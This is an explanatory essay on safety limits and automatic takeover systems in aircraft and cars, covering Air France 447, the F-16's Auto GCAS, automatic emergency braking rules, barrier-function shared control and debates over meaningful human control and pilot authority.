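All of this may have misled the crew, but they did have clues. Both co-pilots recognised that they had lost their speed readings, yet neither called for the procedure for that failure. Crews in earlier incidents with failed speed readings had also tended to dismiss the stall warning, which makes it harder to blame the accident entirely on two unusually poor pilots.

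### The criminal case in France

The accident led to a long prosecution of Airbus and Air France for involuntary manslaughter. A Paris court acquitted both in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court found that they had been imprudent but saw no indisputable causal link with the crash.

On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. According to its summary (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), the court rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' faults had caused the accident, and it faulted Air France for missing and unsuitable training. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge as saying that the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions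 occurred".

AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) pointed out that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019. The appeal goes to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law. No decision had been reported by early October 2026, so the convictions were not final.

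### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave people the leftover tasks that Schutte and colleagues also describe. One is watching a system that almost never fails, which people do poorly over long periods. Another is taking over when it does fail. By then the situation is often abnormal and the operator has had little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which needs help least often, may require the greatest investment in training.

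The co-pilots of Air France 447 fit this description closely. They had no in-flight training in manual flying or handling unreliable speed readings at high altitude. They had practised approaches to a stall at a simulated altitude of about 10,000 feet, but in those exercises they expected the warning and had prepared their response.

Accidents can still become rarer even if crews handle each emergency less well. Suppose that automation hands control back to the crew 100 times in a million flights, and crews mishandle 1 per cent of these cases, causing one accident. If better automation hands control back only ten times, and out-of-practice crews mishandle 5 per cent, there is one accident in two million flights. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to use some of the gain for training. It would count against automation only if crews' error rate rose by a larger factor than the number of handovers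 fell.

### Do limits cause over-reliance?

An autopilot takes away practice because it does the flying. A safety limit usually leaves the pilot or driver in control and acts only at the edge of safe operation, so it should erode everyday skill much less. It may instead erode the ability to recognise that edge, since a pilot who can always pull the stick fully back has little need to judge how close the wing is to stalling.

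Research on lost skill mostly concerns autopilots. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues found that their 16 pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. A crew needs those skills when the automation disengages, so flying well by hand is little evidence on its own that a crew can take over safely.

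Some recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The result may also apply less to safety limits, which would act only occasionally, whereas the software helped throughout the search, as an autopilot helps throughout a flight.

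People can also take more risks because they rely on a limit. Anti-lock brakes are a hard limit: they release the brake whenever a wheel is about to lock, however hard the driver presses. In a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared otherwise identical cars with and without anti-lock brakes. The two groups had about as many accidents, and observers who did not know which cars had the system rated the drivers who had it as less careful. Those drivers seem to have offset the safety benefit by driving faster and braking later.

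Stability control fared better than anti-lock brakes. Webb's comparison of real crashes found a large benefit despite any extra risks that drivers took. One plausible reason is that drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working and learn what they allow, while many never notice stability control. If so, a limit that people can feel reduces surprise but may encourage them to take risks that use up the added safety.

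There is therefore some evidence that limits cause over-reliance, but it is patchy. It is strongest where people can exploit the protection every day, as taxi drivers can with anti-lock brakes. Airline pilots have no reason to fly near the stall on a normal flight, so for them the greater danger is believing that the protection is still active after it has been lost.

### Remedies and how well they have done

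One remedy is to let the operator feel a limit, and its absence, through the controls. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull harder to hold the nose up as the speed falls. An A330 in alternate law does not require this, and it can slow into a stall without any movement of the stick. The BEA thought this might have helped to hide the danger. The two sidesticks also move independently, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. Some newer aircraft, such as the Gulfstream G500, have electronically linked sticks. Rogers's flight tests did not show whether feel helps a surprised pilot after a limit stops working, because the protections worked throughout the tests.

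Touch cues have helped pilots notice mode changes. In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Sklar and Sarter gave pilots in a simulator small devices that vibrated on the wrist when the automation changed mode without a command. These pilots noticed more of the changes, and noticed them sooner, than pilots who had only the usual visual display. The experiment tested whether pilots detected the changes, but did not establish that they would understand them.

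An announcement should also name the cause. On Air France 447, the computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the messages listed only consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. One read "PROT LOST", although the load protection remained. A message that the speeds were unreliable and the aircraft could now stall would have been more useful. The BEA also asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, and suggested that keeping the stall warning available throughout flight might help. These proposals are sensible, but nobody can say how this crew would have responded to the changes.

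Designers could also reduce the number of modes. A system with *n* modes has up to *n*(*n* − 1) possible changes between them, or 6 with three modes and 90 with ten. Fewer fallback laws would give pilots less to remember. But each law keeps as much protection as the remaining sensors allow, so merging them would mean dropping some protections earlier than necessary. The evidence for fewer modes comes mainly from accidents and studies of confusion. A proper test would compare two cockpits that differ mainly in their number of modes.

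Training without the protections has better support. The BEA recommended that pilots practise in every fallback law and recover from stalls at high altitude. Landman's experiment suggests that such practice works best when pilots do not know what is coming. De Boer and Dekker describe a related approach on the Airbus A350, where pilots first learn to control the flight path by hand and then add the automation step by step. They also cite a US safety group of regulators and airlines, which found that training had not completely eliminated errors with flight management systems. A simulator session can show a crew how an aircraft feels without its protections, but it cannot cover every combination of failed sensors and lost limits that the design allows.

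## Systems that take control to prevent a collision

A collision-avoidance system can take the controls from a pilot for a few seconds. This could surprise the pilot more than losing the flight envelope protections, which leaves the pilot in control. The system's designers have to decide how close to a crash the vehicle should come before the system acts, and what the operator can do once it has acted.

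### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or concentrated too long on a target. Air Force Magazine reports that such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Engineers first tried warnings, but Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told the magazine that six warning systems had not changed the F-16's accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and some systems sounded so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

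The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the recovery itself. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the system works out the aircraft's position, scans the map ahead and reduces the terrain to a profile of its highest points. It also continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. When this path touches the profile, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

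The earlier warnings depended on altitude, which is a poor guide to how urgent a dive is. Under the pull-up formula used above for airliners, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 440 feet in a 5 g recovery, while one diving at 60 degrees and 300 metres per second loses about 3,500 feet. A system triggered at a fixed height that saved the second aircraft would take control of the first about 3,000 feet too early. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude, which is simpler to add, for its own version.

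In the 1995 tests, pilots wanted an aggressive recovery to begin about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Burns said her team designed Auto GCAS to act later, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, and one who had not would probably be too late to recover without help. The system therefore rarely conflicts with a pilot who is in control of the situation.

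### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

The developers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, and preventing collisions came last. Hobbs and colleagues describe the detailed rules under each.

The first priority is to "do no harm", which forbids a recovery that would injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable. The system must also stay inactive when the aircraft is refuelling in the air, flying too slowly or flying at too high an angle of attack, and when equipment it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, must not cause the aircraft to roll upside down and pull towards the ground.

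The second requirement, "do not interfere", forbids activation during a landing. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, adds that pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without interruption. Pilots can turn the system off or choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying.

The requirement to "prevent collisions" comes only after these. The system must act when the predicted recovery path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, and must stop as soon as the aircraft is clear. It may not keep control to fly the aircraft somewhere safer or to correct anything else the pilot is doing.

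With this order, the system will sometimes let an aircraft crash. A pilot who passes out at very low speed may get no help, because a hard pull could stall the aircraft. The developers accepted such cases partly because an unwanted recovery can also lead to deaths later. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

Suppose a system prevents 98 per cent of ground collisions while it is on, but pilots turn it off for half their flying. If the danger is spread evenly, it prevents 49 per cent overall. A system that intervenes less readily and prevents only 90 per cent, but that pilots always leave on, prevents almost twice as many collisions. The balance between preventing accidents and avoiding false alarms is different for lift doors, where Hobbs and colleagues note that a false alarm does little harm because people can usually take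 the stairs.

Engineers call an unwanted intervention a nuisance, even if the danger is real and the system only acted before the pilot thought it necessary. A weak recovery can also annoy a pilot who could have waited and then pulled harder. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) therefore defines a nuisance-free recovery as one that is "timely and aggressive". Such a recovery uses at least one control to its permitted maximum and brings the aircraft just to the edge of the safety buffer. A gentler recovery would have to start earlier, so it is not always less intrusive.

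### The rescue of May 2016

On 5 May 2016, a foreign student pilot was practising air combat over Arizona in an F-16, with his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, in another. The student turned at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. A turn this hard drains blood from the brain, and he lost consciousness. His aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds.

The aircraft warned him about his altitude and then warned him to pull up. O'Sullivan called "two recover" over the radio three times, with growing alarm. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

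The student woke to the radio calls. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit), he describes being confused for a second before he saw the ground and pulled back. The system had already activated by then. Research cited by Altunkaya and Özkol found that such a blackout usually incapacitates a pilot for 28 seconds, far longer than the student had.

Taking control is easiest to justify when the pilot is unconscious and warnings have already failed, because the system cannot be interrupting something the pilot means to do. This case is less helpful for deciding what should happen when the pilot is awake and trying to do something else.

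### Pulling with the machine or against it

The team testing an early version of the system in an experimental F-16 at first let pilots override it at any time, because pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed that attitude.

Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, explained that even a slight input in the wrong direction could push the aircraft through the minimum height. In hard recoveries, a 0.3-second override lost hundreds of feet of altitude. This is plausible, because an aircraft diving at 60 degrees and 300 metres per second falls about 250 feet in that time even if the pilot doesn't steepen the dive.

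The designers responded by making the effect of a pilot's input depend on its direction. During a recovery, the pilot cannot roll or yaw the aircraft but can pull harder than the system does, up to the limits on the angle of attack. To stop the recovery, the pilot presses a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushes the stick with 19 pounds of force.

A frightened pilot who sees the ground approaching will usually pull back on the stick, which helps. The first pilot Auto GCAS saved did this and reached 7 g. Air Force Magazine reports that he levelled out about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have managed alone. However, it also quotes Burns giving a much lower height for the recovery, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

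The push is weaker evidence of what the pilot intends because, like the captain's pull on Colgan Air 3407, it may be a mistake. A disoriented pilot who believes the aircraft is upside down might push firmly towards the ground. The paddle is better evidence because nobody uses it to steer. Even so, a pilot needs a quick way to stop a recovery, since the map may be wrong or another aircraft may be directly above.

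The result resembles what Rogers wanted for airliners, a hard limit with a release. The pilot can still stop the system, but a small, unintended movement no longer disrupts its manoeuvre.

### Pilots saved so far

The highest published count is from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, whose *Auto GCAS* page credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page dates its figure, so the difference may only mean that Lockheed Martin updated its page later. Shapiro reported that the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life, and both counts exceed that.

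A count of rescues is usually weak evidence, since the operator might have escaped without help, but this one is stronger because Auto GCAS activates only when almost no reaction time remains. Some of these pilots might still have woken or pulled up just in time, but the late activation makes that unlikely. According to Shapiro, the developers had also flown 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure.

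The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Collisions between fighters have proved harder to prevent than collisions with the ground because both aircraft are moving. The automatic air-collision system developed for the F-16 exchanges data between aircraft to choose compatible manoeuvres. Its designers then had to stop it from steering a pilot into the ground, and stop the ground-collision system from pulling a pilot up into another aircraft.

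AFRL demonstrated a combined system in 2017. Some years later, before further trials planned for 2022, it still lacked a suitable data link. The ground system reached squadrons first partly because it does not need other aircraft to transmit their positions.

### Automatic emergency braking

Cars can take control in a similar way. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to measure the distance to an obstacle and the speed at which the car is approaching it. The distance divided by that speed gives the time to collision, which is how long the driver has left if the speed stays the same.

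A typical system first warns the driver. If the driver does not respond, it brakes partially, which slows the vehicle and jolts the driver as a further warning. It brakes fully when a collision is imminent. If the driver brakes too gently, many systems add the extra force needed.

Drivers can usually release the brakes by steering sharply or pressing the accelerator hard. UN Regulation No. 152, the international standard for these systems in cars, accepts any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator. But a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may also floor it, so this action doesn't reliably show awareness.

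How late can the car wait? If it takes *t* seconds to apply the brakes and then slows at a rate *a*, it can stop for a stationary obstacle only if the time to collision is at least

*t* + *v*/(2*a*).

This is the earlier braking distance divided by the speed *v*, so the time needed to brake grows with speed. The time needed to swerve hardly changes with speed, and in the earlier example, moving 2 metres sideways took about one second. The table assumes a dry road, braking at 8 m/s², and a delay of 0.2 seconds.

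| Speed | Latest time to start braking and still stop | Impact speed if the car waits until 1 second before collision |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 0.8 s | No impact |
| 72 km/h | 1.5 s | 43 km/h |
| 108 km/h | 2.1 s | 82 km/h |

Below about 46 km/h, automatic braking can begin after it is too late to swerve and still stop the car before it hits the obstacle. At higher speeds, the designer has to choose between braking early enough to stop, which may overrule a driver who was about to steer around the obstacle, and braking only once it is too late to swerve, which can only make the crash less severe. The F-16's designers could avoid most of this conflict because they had good measurements of when pilots would pull up. Drivers vary more, and when a driver has not braked, a car cannot easily distinguish failure to see the obstacle from a plan to change lanes.

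### Crashes prevented and crashes caused

The largest American study comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. Its 2025 analysis combined carmakers' equipment records for about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states. Automatic emergency braking made the oldest models 46 per cent less likely to hit the car in front, and the newest 52 per cent less likely. The version that detects pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only about 9 per cent.

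The carmakers' records are important because police reports seldom show whether a car had the system. The sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the main result. The result could still be biased, since people who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully, and drivers can turn many current systems off. But careful owners are unlikely to account for most of the reduction, because it is so large and so specific to the crashes the system targets.

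Braking hard can also cause a collision from behind. In an earlier study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars that had a collision warning and automatic braking with the same models without them. The equipped cars ran into others 50 per cent less often, but other vehicles ran into them 20 per cent more often. If the unequipped cars had 100 crashes of each kind, the equipped ones would have 50 and 120, so the total would still fall, but by only 15 per cent.

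The increase in crashes in which a car with automatic braking is hit from behind should shrink as more of the cars behind have it too. Researchers often use rear-end strikes to estimate how much a car was exposed to traffic, so if automatic braking makes them more common, this method will overstate the system's benefit.

### The American braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. In the tests, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The darkness test addresses a known weakness of earlier pedestrian systems, which Cicchino found gave no measurable benefit at night on unlit roads.

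As issued, the rule does not let carmakers give ordinary drivers a switch that turns the system off at normal driving speeds. It makes an exception for police vehicles, whose drivers may need to hit another car on purpose. Some other controls, such as a towing mode, may disable the braking as a side effect. NHTSA was more permissive with stability control, which drivers sometimes have good reason to turn off, while few have good reason to turn off automatic braking.

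In January 2025, the main American carmakers' association asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. It had argued that cars would have to brake much earlier than drivers expect to meet the 62 mph requirement. By the formula above, a car at that speed must begin full braking about 1.9 seconds before impact, when a driver may still have time to swerve. The carmakers are therefore right that there is a conflict, but NHTSA may still have struck the right balance, because a driver who is looking at a phone gains much more from earlier braking than an attentive driver loses.

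The ban on an off switch makes false interventions more serious, because drivers who distrust automatic braking would have to put up with it. F-16 pilots can turn off Auto GCAS if they distrust it, which put pressure on its developers to avoid unnecessary interventions. Without that pressure, regulators would need to monitor false braking more closely, and the rule's two tests for false interventions would not be enough on their own.

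### Barrier functions and shared control

Auto GCAS transfers control all at once, except for the extra pull it allows the pilot. Other systems gradually reduce the effect of the operator's command as the vehicle approaches the edge of the safe set.

Many of these use a control barrier function. This is a formula that gives each state of the vehicle a number *h*, which is zero at the edge of a safe set and positive inside it. The machine lets *h* fall by no more than a fixed fraction *α* at each step:

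*h*<sub>next</sub> ≥ (1 − *α*)*h*.

If *α* is 0.1 and *h* is 100, for example, the next value must be at least 90, and the one after that at least 81. The vehicle can approach the edge, but only more and more slowly. The system applies the command that satisfies this condition and is closest to the operator's, so a safe command passes through unchanged.

The method needs a suitable formula for *h* and enough computing power to find the best command many times a second. For an aircraft, that can require a heavy calculation of how a small change in the present state would affect the whole backup manoeuvre. Guardrails, the system that Singletary and colleagues tested on the X-62 VISTA, avoids this by mixing the pilot's command with that of the backup manoeuvre:

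command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command.

The number *λ* runs from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the backup manoeuvre does. The computer calculates it as

*λ* = e<sup>−*βh*</sup>,

where *h* is the smallest safety margin that the aircraft would have during a simulated backup manoeuvre. At or below a margin of zero, *λ* stays at 1. The designer chooses *β*. A small value brings the machine in early, while a large one leaves the pilot in control until closer to the limit.

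Suppose a pilot above an altitude floor pushes for 0.5 g, while the backup manoeuvre calls for 1.5 g. With *λ* at 0.2 the aircraft gets 0.7 g, and its nose keeps dropping. At 0.5 it gets the 1 g it needs to hold level flight, and at 0.8 it gets 1.3 g and starts to climb. A pilot who keeps pushing can therefore hold the aircraft a little above the floor, where the two commands balance. A harder push, for 0 g, balances at a *λ* of about 0.67, slightly closer to the floor. The pilot still has some influence but cannot cross the limit, as long as the model is accurate.

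### Pilots trying to break the limits

Singletary and colleagues completed their 14 test scenarios in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, testing the limits first separately and then in combination.

In the load test, the pilot pulled hard, commanding far more than 4 g. Guardrails capped the command at the limit without blending in a backup manoeuvre.

The altitude test used a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, but the aircraft crossed neither. *λ* stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some control. *λ* fell quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit, so the system resisted movement towards danger without obstructing an escape.

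Next, the pilot flew straight at a geofence. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying alongside the boundary. The pilot then tried to roll towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft barely responded because *λ* was close to 1 and Guardrails had effectively taken over.

The tests that combined the fence and the altitude floor were more demanding. In one, the pilot approached both at once with the nose about 5 degrees down. The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled 1 to 3 g to avoid them, before the pilot disengaged the system and ended the test. In another, the pilot turned away from the fence, regained control, then turned back toward it for a second attempt while descending to the floor. Guardrails turned the aircraft away again and let the pilot pull up, but limited the commanded load to 4 g. The longest test lasted ten minutes and included several attempts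 to break the limits.

The designers report a success rate of 100 per cent. The results they show support this for the altitude floor, the ceiling and the fence, but the measured load briefly exceeded its limit. A larger margin or a better model of the controls could prevent that.

Sharing control also caused a problem in the flights. As the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down because *λ* kept rising and falling. The designers could have reduced this by giving the backup manoeuvre more authority near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, and the designers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. Guardrails did not control speed, so it could keep the aircraft from crossing a fence but use up the speed the aircraft needed to manoeuvre later.

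It is less clear what the pilots thought of the system, because the team used their feedback to adjust how the backup turn felt but published no ratings or comments from the flights. Singletary also runs a company that develops this kind of technology, so independent tests would be useful. Because the pilots knew that Guardrails was on and what it would do, the flights tested the limits well but were a poor test of automation surprise.

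### A racing simulator

In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) put 83 people of varied driving skill in a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and asked them directly about their sense of control. The researchers compared unassisted driving with two kinds of assistance, both meant to keep the car on the track and away from other cars.

One was a last-resort system, which left the driver alone until the car reached the calculated edge of the safe set and then took over completely. The other, which the researchers call a human-centred safety filter, used a control barrier function to change the driver's steering and pedal inputs gradually. At a sharp bend, for instance, it could start braking when an inexperienced driver had missed the braking point.

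The computer had no equations for how the simulated car moved. It learned from many practice runs to estimate the car's smallest future safety margin after each possible action, assuming the safest possible driving from then on. The gradual system then looked for the action closest to the driver's own that did not reduce this margin too quickly.

Oh and colleagues found that the gradual system made driving safer and more satisfying than having no help, and drivers did not report less control or comfort. Drivers also felt more in control, more comfortable and more satisfied with it than with the last-resort system, and it was at least as good at preventing failures. Both the driving data and the participants' answers provided statistically significant support for these conclusions.

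The study is good evidence that two systems can protect people similarly well but feel very different to use. It is weaker evidence about real emergencies, because a crash in the simulator hurt nobody and drivers could not feel the forces of a real car. Racing drivers also reach the limit of grip on nearly every bend, so they have constant chances to learn how the system behaves, while a motorist might experience emergency braking once in several years.

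Another limitation is that the estimate of safety is learned. An estimate learned in one simulator may be wrong for a wet road or worn tyres, and practice runs do not prove that the car will stay in the safe set.

### Late takeover or gradual help

The F-16 system and the racing study seem to support opposite designs. Pilots have come to trust Auto GCAS because it intervenes only at the last moment, and then forcefully, whereas the racing drivers preferred help that came in gradually.

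Much of the difference probably comes from how often the system has to act. An F-16 pilot may fly low for an hour without needing a recovery, so help that began early would interfere for much of the flight. A racing driver needs small corrections constantly, and a full takeover at every bend would be exhausting. Drivers on ordinary roads resemble the F-16 pilot when they are about to hit another car, and the racing driver when a system helps them stay in lane.

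A sudden takeover is also clearer to the pilot than shared control. Hobbs and colleagues note that people trust a simple manoeuvre that matches their training, and F-16 pilots already knew how to roll to wings level and pull up. With shared control, the same movement of the stick can have a large effect at one moment and almost none a few seconds later. A pilot who cannot see *λ* might take this for a fault in the controls. Neither the Guardrails flights nor the published conclusions of the racing study show whether operators could tell how much authority they had at any moment.

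Altunkaya and Özkol try to combine the two approaches with a barrier function that adjusts to the aircraft's speed, pitch and bank, so that it can intervene late and forcefully. It recovered the aircraft in 849 of 850 simulated F-16 dives. Pilots would still have to fly with it to show that it avoids nuisance interventions, since that depends partly on when they would have pulled up themselves.

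## Meaningful human control and legal authority

The pilot who tried to roll through the Guardrails fence was holding the stick but hardly steering, and the student who blacked out over Arizona was not steering at all. Both aircraft did what engineers and pilots had agreed on beforehand, so it would be odd to say that nobody was in control.

"Meaningful human control" is an attempt to say which kind of control matters. Campaigners and diplomats first used the phrase about weapons that select their own targets. Veluwenkamp (2022) explains in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that its purpose is to avoid responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and no moral agent is responsible for it.

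### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, gives the best-known definition of the term. It sets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would have done if those facts had been different. For example, one program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but only by relying on the snow that most of the wolves were standing in. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

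Safety limits can have the same flaw. At Warsaw, the computers were meant to detect whether the aircraft had landed, but they responded to the weight on both sides of the landing gear. On Lufthansa 1829, the frozen sensors would have given the same readings whether or not the wing was close to stalling.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. That person need not be in charge at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when the crash happens, but is still responsible because they decided to drink before driving.

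The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Between them, the two groups have all the necessary understanding, but there is still a responsibility gap.

Having one's hands on the controls guarantees neither condition. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in every decision but controls very little. Meaningful human control therefore also differs from the more familiar classification in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023). A person is "in the loop" if the machine needs approval for each action, "on the loop" if the person supervises while it acts, and "out of the loop"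 if it acts independently. An unconscious F-16 pilot is out of the loop, but Auto GCAS still acts in line with the pilot's reasons for avoiding the ground, and its engineers understood what it would do.

Under this definition, tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, but these can be a designer's or a legislator's instead of the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and also that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. If a pilot wants 3 g and the designer has set a limit of 2.5 g, the definition alone cannot determine whose reason counts.

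### A hard limit, a soft limit and a secret one

Airbus's stall protection tracks the reasons of almost all pilots, who almost never pull on the stick in order to stall. The load limit tracks pilots' reasons less completely, because a pilot about to hit a mountain may have good reason to risk bending the wings, and the computers enforce the limit anyway. Both limits can satisfy tracing, because the designers know how they work and pilots learn about them in training. But training can leave things out, and the captain who landed on the Hudson had not been trained in the software features that weakened the effect of his last pull on the stick.

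A soft limit yields to force, whether or not that force serves the operator's reasons. This weakens its apparent advantage in tracking, which is that it lets those reasons prevail. On Colgan Air 3407, the captain overpowered the stick pusher with a pull that served none of his reasons, as he presumably wanted to keep the aircraft flying. The tracing condition also becomes harder to satisfy in one respect, because an operator who pushes through a soft limit has to understand what can happen beyond it.

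Taken literally, tracing requires only one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility. That person could be an engineer, so a limit could pass even if nobody had told the operator about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven close this loophole by adding that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult. A pilot who neglects the check may be to blame if the system later prevents them from acting as they should. But pilots cannot inspect software themselves, so they depend on engineers and inspectors, who bear the responsibility if they fail in that task.

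MCAS was not strictly a limit, but it did overrule pilots, and it fails even the literal test. Boeing had not told the Lion Air pilots about it, and those at Boeing who knew about it wrongly relied on crews to deal with a fault. This resembles the case of the programmers and the commanders.

### The pilots' argument

In his report for the American pilots' union, Rogers argues from the pilot's responsibility to the pilot's authority. His reasoning has roughly these steps:

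1. The pilot in command is legally and morally responsible for the safety of the flight.
2. It is unjust to hold people responsible for an outcome while denying them the authority to change it.
3. A hard limit takes away some of this authority, possibly at the moment when it would decide the outcome.
4. A hard limit is therefore unjust to the pilot.

Rogers also thinks that hard limits are unsafe, because blocking a pilot's command assumes that the designer has considered every contingency and has better judgement than the pilot. After the Warsaw accident, the Polish investigators recommended studying an emergency way to use the spoilers and reversers regardless of the computers' landing logic. Rogers also objected to a plan under which the aircraft that became the A380 might have climbed automatically after a ground-proximity warning. He had seen such warnings at high altitude in a holding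 pattern, where aircraft circle while waiting to land, because the radio altimeter can pick up another aircraft below. An automatic climb there could cause a collision, and he called such a system without an override "unconscionable".

More recent figures give the safety argument some support. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, cite a study of major incidents in which pilots had prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of the incidents, and in more than 45 per cent of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction, so the pilots had to work out what to do. But the figures do not show how often the pilots needed to go outside the flight envelope, which a hard limit would prevent.

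### Replies to the argument

No pilot has ever had unlimited authority. Rogers points out that mechanical controls have stops, and that a pilot cannot demand 90 degrees of elevator. He also says that authority does not include a right to risk the aircraft's structure unless the alternative is hitting the ground. So the third premise cannot mean that every restriction wrongs the pilot. But a mechanical stop stays in the same place, while a software limit depends on the computer's estimate of the aircraft's state. Pilots can get used to a fixed stop, but it is much harder to prepare for a limit that suddenly applies in level flight because two sensors have frozen.

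A limit can also help operators do what they want on reflection. When pilots agreed that a slight movement of the stick should no longer interrupt the F-16's automatic recovery, they used their authority in advance to restrain themselves in an emergency. Airline pilots have less say, because the manufacturer chooses the limits and the airline chooses the aircraft. It is therefore partly a guess that a limit matches what they would want on reflection, though a very safe guess for limits that prevent stalling.

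The strongest objection is to the first premise. Responsibility does not always have to rest with the pilot. If a computer refuses a command that would have saved the aircraft, we can hold the designer responsible for that refusal and the pilot responsible for everything else. The charge of injustice fails, provided that courts and employers actually divide responsibility this way.

Neogi and colleagues describe an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one agent has the authority to do a task and another is responsible for the result. The responsible agent must then monitor the other, which adds work. If the law holds pilots responsible for what the computers do, pilots have to monitor the computers. If it makes the manufacturer responsible instead, pilots have less reason to monitor them, although pilots may still be the only people able to notice a fault in time.

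Shifting the blame to the designer does not protect the passengers either. Even if everyone agreed that the designer was at fault, a pilot blocked from making a necessary pull-up would still hit the mountain. The reply therefore does not answer the safety argument, which depends on how often the machine is wrong compared with the pilot.

### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility may also stay with a human operator when it should shift elsewhere. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest operator can take the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over it, and that this protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

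Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers soon blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from misleading readings for another tank.

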